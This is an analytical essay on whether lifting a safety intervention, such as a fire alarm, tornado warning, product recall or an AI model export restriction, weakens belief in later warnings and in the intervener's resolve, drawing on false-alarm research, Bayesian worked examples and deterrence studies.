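# How reversing a safety intervention affects the credibility of later ones

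## What counts as a reversed safety intervention

A safety intervention is an act that stops or restricts something to prevent harm. For example, a regulator grounds an aircraft, a drug company recalls a medicine, a city orders people out of a tower block, or an AI company withholds a model it has finished training. Many of these interventions are later lifted, and people may then take the next one less seriously. Weather forecasters have long feared this and call it the "cry wolf effect".

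The Star's *The alarms that cried wolf* (2026) describes a fire alarm that went off at 4am in a Malaysian condominium. Anna Tee, a resident who had just come home from a night shift, opened her door and saw none of her neighbours leaving. She checked the residents' Facebook group and looked for smoke through the corridor windows. When she tried the stairwell, a security guard told her it was probably a false alarm, and she went back to bed.

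Farid Wajdi Akashah, a fire safety specialist at University Malaya, told the newspaper that every alarm without an emergency leaves people a little less responsive to the next. He also said that one of the biggest mistakes managers make is to announce that an alarm was false without explaining the cause or the remedy, because residents then assume that the management doesn't understand the problem or that the system is unreliable. If he is right, what residents learn from a false alarm depends a good deal on why it stopped and whether anyone explains the reason to them.

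### Triggers, thresholds and false alarms

The intervener is whoever orders the intervention: a regulator, a government, a company or a board. The target is whoever the order stops or restricts. The trigger is the finding or event that should prompt the intervention, and the threshold is the level of evidence or capability at which the trigger fires. For a smoke detector, the trigger is smoke and the threshold is a certain density of smoke.

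A warning or intervention can turn out in four ways, which Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, set out in a table that US weather forecasters use to score themselves. With "intervention" put beside "warning", it looks like this:

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or intervention | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning or intervention | Miss | All clear |

The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the total number of warnings, which is hits plus false alarms. For American tornado warnings it is about 75%. MHCLG's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (2026), the housing ministry's official count, lists 251,479 false alarms and 177,219 fires attended by crews in England that year, a ratio of about 59%.

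A high ratio of false alarms does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. Someone who sets the warning threshold at a one-in-four chance of disaster accepts that most warnings will be false. Officials and the public also do not always mean the same thing by "false alarm". Forecasters score a tornado warning as false if no tornado came, if nobody could confirm one, or if it struck at another place or time. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 804 Americans in which some people counted a tornado that changed direction as a near miss, while others thought a false alarm meant a siren going off by accident. The English figures include broken apparatus, honest mistakes by callers and malicious calls, and only some of those are problems with the detectors.

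A reversal is the lifting or undoing of an intervention, for whatever reason. Much of the argument about crying wolf confuses reversals with false alarms. An intervention that was right can still be reversed, as when a regulator closes a contaminated factory and reopens it after a clean-up. A false alarm can also go unreversed, as when a regulator bans a harmless product and never lifts the ban.

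### Five reasons for lifting an intervention

Suppose a manager evacuates a building, firefighters search every floor and find only steam from a bathroom, and the manager lets everyone back in. This is a reversal by disproof, because there was never any danger. People have some reason to trust the detectors less, but no reason to think the manager weak, since the building stayed shut until the search was over. People still have to believe the disproof, though. In January 2018, Hawaii's authorities sent a false alert of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to cancel it. UCI News reported a study of Twitter posts from that day, which found that anxiety persisted even after the emergency agency and a member of Congress had posted corrections. Some users did not know whether to believe them. The withdrawal comes from the same sender as the warning, so doubt created by the warning can extend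 to the withdrawal.

Or the firefighters found a burning pan and put it out. A repair of this kind reflects well on both the detectors and the manager, and the reopening ought to make the next alarm more believable. But to people on the pavement, it looks exactly like the bathroom steam, because both times an alarm sounds, they wait in the cold, and then they go back upstairs. Unless somebody tells them about the fire in the kitchen, they may treat the two nights as the same.

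The manager may also have reopened because the ground-floor shopkeepers were losing trade and complained, even though nobody had learned anything more about the fire. The shopkeepers now know that complaining works and roughly how much it takes, so they will probably start sooner next time. Of the five reasons for reopening, pressure is the most direct evidence of how firm the manager is. It is poor evidence about the danger, because a manager can give in just as easily when the fire is real.

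A change of rule is harder to interpret. Suppose the manager resets the detectors to sound only in thicker smoke, so that tonight's smoke no longer sets them off. If the manager made the change after a careful study of nuisance alarms, fewer of the remaining alarms will be false, and each deserves more belief. But the manager may instead have given in to pressure to open the shops and recorded the decision as a rule change. A change made while the alarm is ringing is more suspect than one made on a quiet day, though the timing doesn't settle the question, because people often discover that a rule is badly drawn when they have to apply it.

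Finally, the order may have reached its time limit and expired, as tornado warnings do. Expiry shows only that nobody renewed the order, not whether the danger has passed. Letting the order lapse is no sign of weakness if the intervener announced the limit at the start, but it can be if everyone expected an extension.

Outsiders seldom see which of these happened. They hear the reason the intervener gives, and interveners have a motive to choose a flattering one. *Backing Out Or Backing In?* (Levy et al., 2015) reports an experiment on public reactions to a president who breaks his word about using military force. People punished a president who backed out of a threat less when he cited new information. An intervener who has yielded to pressure therefore has an incentive to cite new evidence instead, and observers have a reason to discount such claims when no evidence comes with them. Reasons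 also overlap. On June 30, 2026, the US Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A review by itself is compatible with disproof, repair or pressure.

### The two parts of credibility

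Credibility here has two parts: belief that a warning signals real danger, and belief that the intervener has resolve. Resolve, a concept from the study of military threats, is the willingness to keep an intervention in place despite its drawbacks and the pressure to lift it. A reversal can damage one belief without damaging the other. Disproof of the danger mostly affects belief in the warning, while giving in to pressure mostly affects belief in resolve. An intervener that kept a closure going long after everyone could see that the danger was imaginary would strengthen its reputation for resolve but weaken trust in its judgement.

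Authority, the legal and political power to act, is different from credibility. An inspector whom nobody believes can still close a factory, while a scientist whom everybody believes may have no power to do so. When a court voids an order because the agency never had the power to issue it, the agency loses authority, but the evidence about the danger doesn't change. People often obey because they fear a fine, so compliance can continue for years after they stop believing the agency. An observer who measures only compliance will miss this loss of credibility until an intervention depends on goodwill.

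Different audiences care about different things. Targets watch for resolve because they want to know whether an order will hold if they resist it. Members of the public mainly need to know whether the danger is real, so they can decide whether to leave a building or stop taking a pill. A rival firm deciding whether to pause may look at what the company that paused lost and whether it gained anything. The intervener's own staff have to notice the trigger and report it, and they may not bother if the last person who did ended up looking foolish.

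These audiences also watch each other. Tee took her cue from neighbours who stayed put and from a guard. NFPA Journal (2017), a fire protection magazine, describes much the same thing at an airport, where the public's poor response to alarms was to be expected because employees did nothing to confirm that the alarms were real. The employees had heard many false alarms and were anxious not to disrupt operations. When a few dozen staff stop believing alarms, they can lead thousands of passengers to ignore them too, though most of those passengers have never heard a false alarm in that building.

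### Harm that nobody sees

An intervention that works removes the evidence that it was needed. Doctors who use software to predict illness often face this problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a program that predicts a fall in blood pressure within six hours for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure doesn't fall. Anyone who later compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the program overestimates the risk.

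Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can get. A regulator orders 100 recalls, and in 60 of them the product really is dangerous. The recalls prevent all injury in 45 of those 60 cases. The public sees injuries in 15 cases and counts 85 false alarms, when the true number is 40. In general, if a share *p* of interventions meets a real danger, and the intervention fully prevents the harm in a share *e* of those cases, then:

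true false alarm ratio = 1 − *p*

apparent false alarm ratio = 1 − *p*(1 − *e*)

As *e* approaches 1, the apparent ratio also approaches 1, whatever the value of *p*, so by this measure a regulator who is always right and always effective looks the same as one who is always wrong.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the effect in simulations. They used a published model that predicts harm from patients' records and simulated doctors treating more of the patients it flagged, with varying success. The model's scores fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, though its real accuracy had not changed. In a further simulation, warnings that raised the probability of treatment by 0.16 put the apparent share of correct warnings off by about 65%. The distortion is also one-sided, because when the model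 gives no warning, nobody acts on it and its misses are still counted, whereas a correct warning that leads doctors to prevent the harm looks like a false alarm.

Withholding warnings at random would show how many are correct, but this is hard to defend once doctors rely on them. Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating how far the warnings lowered the overall rate of harm, dividing that by the share of cases that drew a warning, and adding the share of warnings that harm visibly followed. If the 100 recalls came from a market of 1,000 products, they lowered the rate of harm by 45 in 1,000, or 0.045. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.45, and adding the visible 0.15 gives the true share, 0.60. But the method needs a sound estimate of the intervention's effect, which requires many similar cases and an untestable assumption that no hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome. A government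 that halts one AI model once has no such set of cases. Sometimes there is physical evidence, such as a contaminated batch or the burnt pan. Otherwise people have to argue about what would have happened, and an intervener who raised a false alarm can claim to have prevented a disaster just as easily as one who did.

Tornado warnings are convenient for research on false alarms because they prompt people to take shelter without affecting the tornado, so anyone can check afterwards whether it came. Recalls, shutdowns and pauses are much harder to judge because they change the hazard itself. If no harm follows, the intervention may have prevented it. This difference affects how much weight evidence from tornado warnings deserves.

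### The claim and what would count against it

The claim to be tested is that once an intervener has lifted a safety intervention, people become less likely to believe the next warning, obey the next order or, where the decision is theirs, give one. If credibility is lower only in comparison with never having intervened, the original order did the damage, and the remedy is a better threshold for intervening. Strictly, the reversal caused a loss only if credibility is lower than it would have been had the order stayed in force. Studies that compare places with many and few false alarms are mainly evidence about the first kind of loss.

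If people who have lived through many false alarms respond to the next warning as readily as anyone else, that would count against the claim. The evidence on this conflicts. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the false alarm ratio increases expected tornado deaths by between 12% and 29%. Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action.

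The claim would also need narrowing if credibility fell after interveners gave in to pressure but held steady after disproof or repair, because the damage would then come from yielding rather than from reversal itself. The evidence against the claim would be stronger if a well-explained reversal left people more trusting than before, or if interveners criticized for one needless closure ordered the next just as quickly. The idea of lost resolve also depends on a penalty for inconsistency, and *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a replication of the experiment by Levy and colleagues, raises the possibility that researchers have overstated that penalty.

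## How false alarms change belief in the next warning

A false alarm is evidence about how reliable its source is. If a forecaster warns of a tornado and none comes, residents have slightly more reason to think the forecaster is careless, and so slightly less reason to take shelter at the next warning. The size of this effect depends on what they thought of the forecaster beforehand and whether they noticed the false alarm.

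### An inspector of unknown quality

Bayesian updating, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, gives a way to work out the size of the loss. Suppose a town hires a new safety inspector. Residents think there is a 0.7 chance that the inspector is good, which here means that half of the inspector's warnings are true. Otherwise the inspector is poor, and only a tenth are true. At the start, the chance that a warning will be true is:

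0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

The first warning turns out to be false. Good inspectors give false warnings half the time and poor ones nine times in ten, so residents should now lean further towards "poor". The chance that the inspector is good becomes:

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.35 / 0.62 ≈ 0.565

The chance that the next warning will be true is then:

0.565 × 0.5 + 0.435 × 0.1 ≈ 0.33

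Repeating the calculation for longer records gives:

| What residents have seen | Chance that the inspector is good | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| One false alarm | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Two false alarms | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Three false alarms | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Two false alarms, then a true warning | 0.78 | 0.41 |

This is the mildest and most reasonable form of the cry-wolf effect. Each false alarm lowers belief by a few points, and belief can never fall below 0.1 because even a poor inspector is sometimes right. Belief also recovers quickly, since one true warning outweighs nearly three false alarms. A good inspector is five times as likely as a poor one to give a true warning, while a poor inspector is only 1.8 times as likely as a good one to give a false warning.

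The loss comes entirely from the residents' uncertainty about the inspector. If they had started out 95% sure that the inspector was good, one false alarm would have lowered the chance of the next warning being true only from 0.48 to about 0.47. If they had been certain that the inspector was poor, another false alarm would not have changed their belief at all. Credibility can therefore stay stable even when the false alarm ratio is high. People who know that three quarters of tornado warnings are false, and have allowed for it, don't trust the warnings any less after another false one.

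People can also believe a warning less without changing what they do. A sensible person takes a precaution when the chance of danger exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Someone who can leave a building in two minutes might go at a 5% chance of fire, and would still go after three false alarms. A shopkeeper who has to close for the day might do so only if the chance is above 30%. They would close after one false alarm, when they put the chance at 33%, but not after two, when they put it at 27%.

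### A danger that somebody fixed

Suppose the inspector closes a building because of faulty wiring, an electrician replaces the wiring, and the inspector lets everyone back in. Residents who know about the wiring should treat the closure as a true warning. The chance that the inspector is good rises to 0.92 and the chance that the next warning is true rises to 0.47, so the reversal doesn't weaken belief in the warnings.

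Residents who see only a closure and a reopening cannot tell whether the alarm was false or a real danger was repaired. If they assume that nothing was wrong, they will arrive at 0.33, as they would after a known false alarm. More careful residents would allow for repairs that they never hear about. If half of all real dangers end in a quiet repair, 75% of a good inspector's closures end in an uneventful reopening (50% false alarms plus 25% quiet repairs), against 95% of a poor inspector's. An uneventful reopening is then weaker evidence of a poor inspector than a known false alarm, and the chance that the next warning is true falls only to 0.36. If every real danger ended in a quiet repair, uneventful reopenings would be equally common under both kinds of inspector, and belief would stay at 0.38.

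People who cannot tell a repair from a false alarm ought to react less strongly to either, though this takes some sophistication. The inspector who keeps quiet about the wiring gives up the rise to 0.47, a larger loss than the false alarm would have caused.

Weather forecasters mostly don't tell the public when a warning turns out to be false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) notes that the US National Weather Service broadcasts its warnings widely but has no official or informal way to tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why. It also doesn't publicise each area's yearly false alarm ratio, so residents have to form their own impression from the storms they live through.

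### Alarms in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide exactly how many alarms are false and make sure that everyone notices. Under those conditions the cry-wolf effect appears fairly reliably. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, in *Cry Wolf* (1984), described a series of experiments that began with a simple threat and then added protective behaviour and a task for the volunteers. Breznitz made the threats intense because he theorised that individual differences matter less under strong stress. He found a strong and consistent loss of response to threats that followed a false alarm. But volunteers in such an experiment have only the experimenter's word to go on and cannot check for the threat themselves.

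In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that needed both thought and coordination, and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest went to extremes and treated all the alarms alike.

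Matching is a poor strategy because students who answer a quarter of the alarms, without knowing which are true, will ignore three quarters of the real emergencies. They should answer every alarm if missing an emergency is more than three times as bad as making an unnecessary check, and none if it is less than three times as bad. People who behave like these students would respond a little less after each false alarm, even when they should keep responding as before.

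The most useful of these experiments for the question of reversals concerns salt. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computerised decision aid. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night brought a penalty of $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. The game lasted 60 nights, and 18 of them froze. Different groups got aids with different thresholds, which gave them different numbers of false alarms and misses. The results for the 300 or so students who received advice were:

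| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | Advice that proved false | Freezing nights with no advice to salt | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Compliance compares the students' decisions with those of a group that got no advice, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, consistent with the fable. Compliance rose too, but then fell sharply in the group with the fewest false alarms, whose aid had failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Those students said they trusted the aid but ignored its advice. The most likely reason is the missed freezes, since misses can undermine a warning system just as false alarms do.

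Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. This is weak evidence that false alarms don't matter, because the change lowered the false-alarm ratio by only four percentage points. Telling students the probability of frost had a much larger effect. With the threshold at 20%, adding the probability to the aid's advice raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and also improved decisions.

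Stating a probability makes a false alarm look less like a mistake. If the aid only recommends salting the roads, it looks wrong when the night stays mild. If it also gives a 30% chance of frost, the student should expect a mild night, so a mild night is hardly evidence against the aid. Explaining the reasoning in general terms doesn't seem to have the same effect. In an earlier experiment with the same game, some students read a worked calculation of why the aid recommended salt so often, and others read that following it would leave them better off in the long run even though many nights would turn out mild. Neither group trusted the aid more than students who had read no explanation.

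Laboratory results are less consistent when the alarm resembles one from everyday life. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, a pair of experiments on road hazards, found that people ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were reliable. It cites some driving-simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance hardly varied with the false alarm rate. Drivers may not need the sound because they can see the road.

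### Tornadoes, deaths and shelters

Tornado warnings offer the best field evidence, because the United States issues many of them and checks whether a tornado followed each one. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 hurt more people where recent warnings had more often been false. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others steady, such as the tornado's strength, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much notice people had. Besides the increase in deaths described earlier, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the false alarm ratio increases expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

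Casualty records measure the harm that warnings are meant to prevent, and they don't rely on survey respondents' memories. But they don't show whether anyone heard a warning, disbelieved it and failed to take cover. Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that they infer this step. Places where forecasters struggle to tell tornadoes from harmless rotation may also differ from other places in unmeasured ways, which a regression cannot adjust for. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* later reported that American forecasters had adopted a higher threshold for warning, which made them more likely to miss tornadoes and left residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that there was merit in reducing false alarms despite those risks.

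Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in U.S. counties within a few weeks of a tornado or tornado warning there and asked what people had done. They completed 804 interviews after 17 events, then compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio over about three years.

People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. Each additional percentage point lowered the odds of acting by about 2%, so a ratio ten points higher would reduce an even chance of acting to about 45%. Sheltering fell more steeply. Among people who either sheltered or did nothing, the same increase would reduce an even chance of sheltering to about 38%. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative link between false alarms and protective behaviour. Most earlier research on tornadoes, hurricanes and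 floods had found no link.

They also urged "significant caution", with good reason. Only 11% of the numbers they called led to an interview, and the people who answered their landlines were disproportionately white, female and over 65. A more serious problem is that everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different ratios. Yazoo County in Mississippi and the Bronx differ in many ways besides their false alarms. With so few counties, one or two unusual ones could produce the whole result.

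Most respondents did not know how often their warnings were false. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area, from 1 for never to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. Once the researchers had allowed for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict the rating, and the rating did not predict whether people took shelter. If false alarms were changing people's behaviour, they were doing so even though people could not report how frequent they were.

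Lim and colleagues repeated this comparison on a larger scale, with online surveys in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. Respondents estimated the false alarm ratio at about 39% on average. The actual ratio for their counties averaged 87% to 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. Respondents' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual ratios.

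The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict protective action in the surveys by Lim and colleagues. The published margins of error make it unlikely that an effect was hidden because the ratios were all so high. A ten-point rise in the ratio went with odds of acting that were 3% to 6% higher, and the 95% confidence intervals allow for a fall of 6% at most. Trainor and colleagues estimated a fall of 18%, so the two studies disagree. Their different definitions of protective action don't explain the disagreement, because Lim and colleagues asked about physical steps such as going to a safe place, and Trainor and colleagues found the larger effect for sheltering.

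The southeastern surveys also found that the more frequent people thought false alarms were, the more likely they were to report having acted, with the odds rising by almost 1% for each point. Perhaps false alarms make people vigilant, but it seems at least as plausible that acting on warnings makes people more aware of false alarms. A family that spends half an hour in a windowless bathroom will notice that no tornado came, while people who slept through the siren may never find out. Lim and colleagues call the result puzzling, and cite a study of Nebraska undergraduates in which those who thought false alarms were more frequent were less likely to seek shelter.

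People have equally mixed expectations about how they would respond after a false alarm. In the same surveys, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 44% agreed that they would be more critical of them. A person could do both. Over half said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Their feelings were less divided, with relief and gratitude rising sharply when a warning proved false and anger hardly changing. However, they answered an online questionnaire outside an emergency, and people are bad at predicting what they will do during one.

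### Controllers who can see for themselves

Air traffic controllers get far more false alarms than the average resident of Alabama. Their computers sound a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in centres handling high-altitude traffic were nuisances, based on the length of the alerts and the timing of controllers' responses. If repeated false alarms were enough to make people disbelieve warnings, controllers should be among the most affected.

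In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts for signs that false alerts had harmed controllers' responses. They classed 45% of the alerts as false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the team found no sign that they ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. Often they had already turned one of the aircraft before the alert went off. In a conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, the team also reported that centres with higher false alert rates had no more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

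These controllers ignored false alarms because they could tell the alarms were false. They had the radar in front of them and had usually assessed the situation before the alert, so they could discount it without ignoring the danger. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to picture from the screen, controllers relied more on the alerting system yet complied with it less, so this protection weakens when people can't judge the danger for themselves.

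Anna Tee tried to do what controllers do when she looked for smoke in the condominium. But smoke in a corridor is poor evidence about a fire three floors down, and the half of tornado survey respondents who would look for more information may have only minutes to do it. Checking protects people from the cry-wolf effect only if it is quick and accurate.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement arises because people don't register every false alarm. Residents in the worked example see every warning and learn how each one ended, and laboratory volunteers are in nearly the same position. But the southeastern counties averaged fewer than 13 tornado warnings in five years, and a resident might have been at work for some, asleep for others, and unsure about the rest because a violent thunderstorm arrived instead. Someone who shelters during a tornado warning and comes out to find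 that a tree has fallen through the garage is unlikely to consider the warning a false alarm. On this account, the actual false alarm ratio has little effect because few residents have an accurate sense of it.

That explanation fits the surveys by Lim and colleagues well but those by Trainor and colleagues badly. In the Trainor surveys, the actual false-alarm ratio predicted behaviour even though people couldn't estimate it. False alarms may influence people indirectly, for example when a local broadcaster stops interrupting programmes or neighbours stop going downstairs, and others follow. People may also learn from experience without keeping a tally they could report to an interviewer. Or the association may be an accident of which 17 counties had storms in those years. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right, but chance deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a study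 five times the size found no association.

People also differ over whether a false alarm reflects badly on the warner. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to describe a false alarm. About 41% described a reasonable warning that had not come true, while 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of these said that the forecasters had lied. Another 2% denied that a false tornado alarm was possible. In Bayesian terms, a listener who thinks that any competent forecaster would have issued the same warning has no reason to think less of this one. However, the definition people gave did not predict how readily they took shelter.

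Residents of a county with many warnings may have decided long ago how far to trust them. If so, comparing that county with another measures settled opinions, not how much one new false alarm would change them. Experiments test people who are still deciding how far to trust the warnings, which is when the model predicts the greatest losses of trust. Settling the question for public warnings would require following the same members of the public from one false alarm to the next, which no study described here did.

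My reading of the field evidence, if a forecaster had to act on it tomorrow,

 is that the cry-wolf effect among the general public is small, and possibly nil, as long as warnings are frequent and sheltering is cheap. The casualty figures are the main reason for not dismissing it altogether.

### From frequent warnings to rare shutdowns

Grounding an airliner or halting a product differs from issuing a tornado warning in ways that mostly make a false alarm more damaging to credibility. One difference is that these interventions get more publicity. When a regulator shuts down a well-known product and reopens it a month later, both decisions make the news, whereas the public underestimates tornado forecasters' false alarm ratio by half or more. The reassuring results from the southeastern states depend heavily on people not noticing false alarms, so they carry over poorly to highly publicized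 interventions.

Rare interventions also leave people with little experience to judge by. An agency that orders one shutdown in a decade is like the new inspector, whose reliability the town doesn't yet know, and its first false alarm will change people's beliefs more than a forecaster's fiftieth. In the worked example, one true warning was enough to undo two false alarms. A county with two or three tornado warnings a year may not wait very long for a true one, but an agency that rarely intervenes might wait twenty years. If the agency then prevents the harm, the public may not recognise that the warning was true.

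Whether people obey a warning also depends on how much they lose by obeying it. For most people, a one-in-four chance of a tornado easily justifies twenty minutes in a basement, so their belief can fall a long way before they stop sheltering. A company facing months of lost sales is more like the shopkeeper, whose decision changed with a drop from 0.33 to 0.27. Small losses of belief that never show up in studies of sheltering could therefore change whether a firm cooperates with a voluntary pause.

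The target of a shutdown often knows a good deal about the hazard. An airline, for example, has its own engineers and maintenance records, so like the air traffic controllers it can judge a particular warning without relying on the warner's reputation. Unlike the controllers, though, a firm has a commercial motive to find the evidence unconvincing, and it can cite a regulator's past false alarms to justify its doubts.

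There is little direct evidence about rare alarms. The study of Hawaii's false missile alert used more than a million Twitter posts, according to UCI News, but the researchers measured anxiety, which doesn't show whether people would take cover the next time. Volcanic evacuations are a closer parallel to a shutdown because they can empty towns for months. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean with the failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. No eruption followed the La Soufrière evacuation, but later assessments judged it justified, while the failures to warn drew lasting criticism.

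Those cases suggest that people can forgive a very costly false alarm, and that a miss may do an institution more harm. But there are only a few of them, and the verdicts come from people studying the records years later, whose view is different from that of a farmer who spent that winter away from the farm. The volcano researchers also accept that repeated false alarms can weaken the public's response. They recommend presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, instead of a prediction of an eruption. The salt experiment supports that advice, at least for students with play money. An official who closed the mountain on a stated one-in-five chance of an eruption would have much less to explain when it did not erupt.

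## How backing down changes belief in the intervener's resolve

Giving in to pressure mainly damages belief in an intervener's resolve. Much of the research on this damage comes from the study of military threats, where scholars have debated since the 1960s whether opponents are less likely to believe a government after it has backed down once.

### Why one retreat might lead to another

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument that backing down weakens belief in the intervener's resolve. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he held that American threats depended on one another, because if the United States failed to react in one place, Soviet leaders would not believe that it would react in another. He illustrated this with a fantasy in which Americans let the Soviet Union take California and then attack in full force when it reaches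 for Texas. The Soviets, he wrote, could "sue for breach of promise", because the Americans had practically told them that they could have Texas too.

If Schelling is right, a government that yields loses some of others' belief in its resolve, along with the thing it gives up. It can't limit that loss by announcing that it never cared, because a commitment that a speech could cancel would have been worthless from the start. After East Germany built the Berlin Wall, American officials argued that nobody had violated their essential rights, but they never fully persuaded the people who had expected them to act. Schelling's best example is from ancient Spain, where Rome had failed to defend its ally Saguntum against Hannibal. When Roman envoys then asked the Volciani, another Spanish people, for an alliance, an elder told them to look for friends somewhere nobody had heard of Saguntum.

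Opponents can also wear down a commitment without openly challenging it. Schelling describes a child who, told to stay out of the water, sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades. The owner of a closed factory might similarly ask to run one machine for maintenance, then to finish one old order. Each request is too small to fight over, but together they may end the closure before anyone formally lifts it.

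An opponent can make a retreat look like a defeat. According to Schelling, from 1958 the Chinese Communists kept up enough military pressure on Quemoy, a small island held by their Nationalist rivals, that the United States could not drop its commitment there without seeming to flee. A company that campaigns loudly against a recall puts the regulator in much the same position. If tests later clear the product and the regulator rightly withdraws the recall, it will look as if it gave in to the company.

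### Power and interests

In a 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, the political scientist Daryl Press used American and British archives from the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958 to 1962 to test whether leaders judge threats by whether earlier ones were carried out. Soviet leaders repeatedly made threats and then dropped them. American and British officials took Soviet threats more seriously as time went on, although on Schelling's account they should have believed each new one less. Press explains this by the balance of power and by what each side had at stake.

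Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, reported the same pattern in German decisions of the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. Hitler's remark in 1939, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich", appears to count against this explanation because it sounds like a judgement based on past conduct. Press's answer, as reported in The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'*, is that Hitler and the German military reasoned largely from the balance of forces.

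Press later turned this work into a book, *Calculating Credibility*. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, quotes its central claim that if a country has the power to carry out a threat and an interest in doing so, others will believe it "even if the country has bluffed in the past". In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*, Press also describes leaders who take care to keep their own commitments but ignore whether their adversaries keep theirs. If regulators behave the same way, some may be keeping needless orders in force to impress companies that ignore whether regulators have backed down before.

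Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) replied that Press had looked for the effects of reputation too late. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already used an opponent's history to estimate how much that opponent cares. Records of their discussions during the crisis therefore mention the opponent's interests, even though its past conduct shaped the estimate. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had avoided using force over colonial questions ever since Suez in 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. A historian who read only the papers from after the invasion would find little trace of that reasoning.

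Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which countries get challenged, using records of 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to war. They counted a country as having yielded if it gave in without using force, and assumed that the memory of this faded steadily over ten years. After accounting for military strength, distance, alliances, type of government and how often the country got into disputes, they found that a country that had yielded in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade.

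The effect was weaker among countries that had no part in the earlier dispute, which were about 60% more likely to challenge the country that yielded. Yielding over territory was associated with a more than fifteenfold rise in the chance of another territorial challenge, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges that could have been due to chance. Replacing the leader who had backed down made no detectable difference.

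These figures come from comparing countries that yielded with countries that didn't, so a hidden weakness could explain part of the difference. A government with a divided cabinet may give in more often, and its rivals may challenge it because they can see the division. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also compared each pair of countries with itself over time, and the association held, which rules out permanent weaknesses as the explanation but not temporary ones. The fifteenfold figure needs particular care because a country with an unsettled border has more occasions both to yield over territory and to face another claim.

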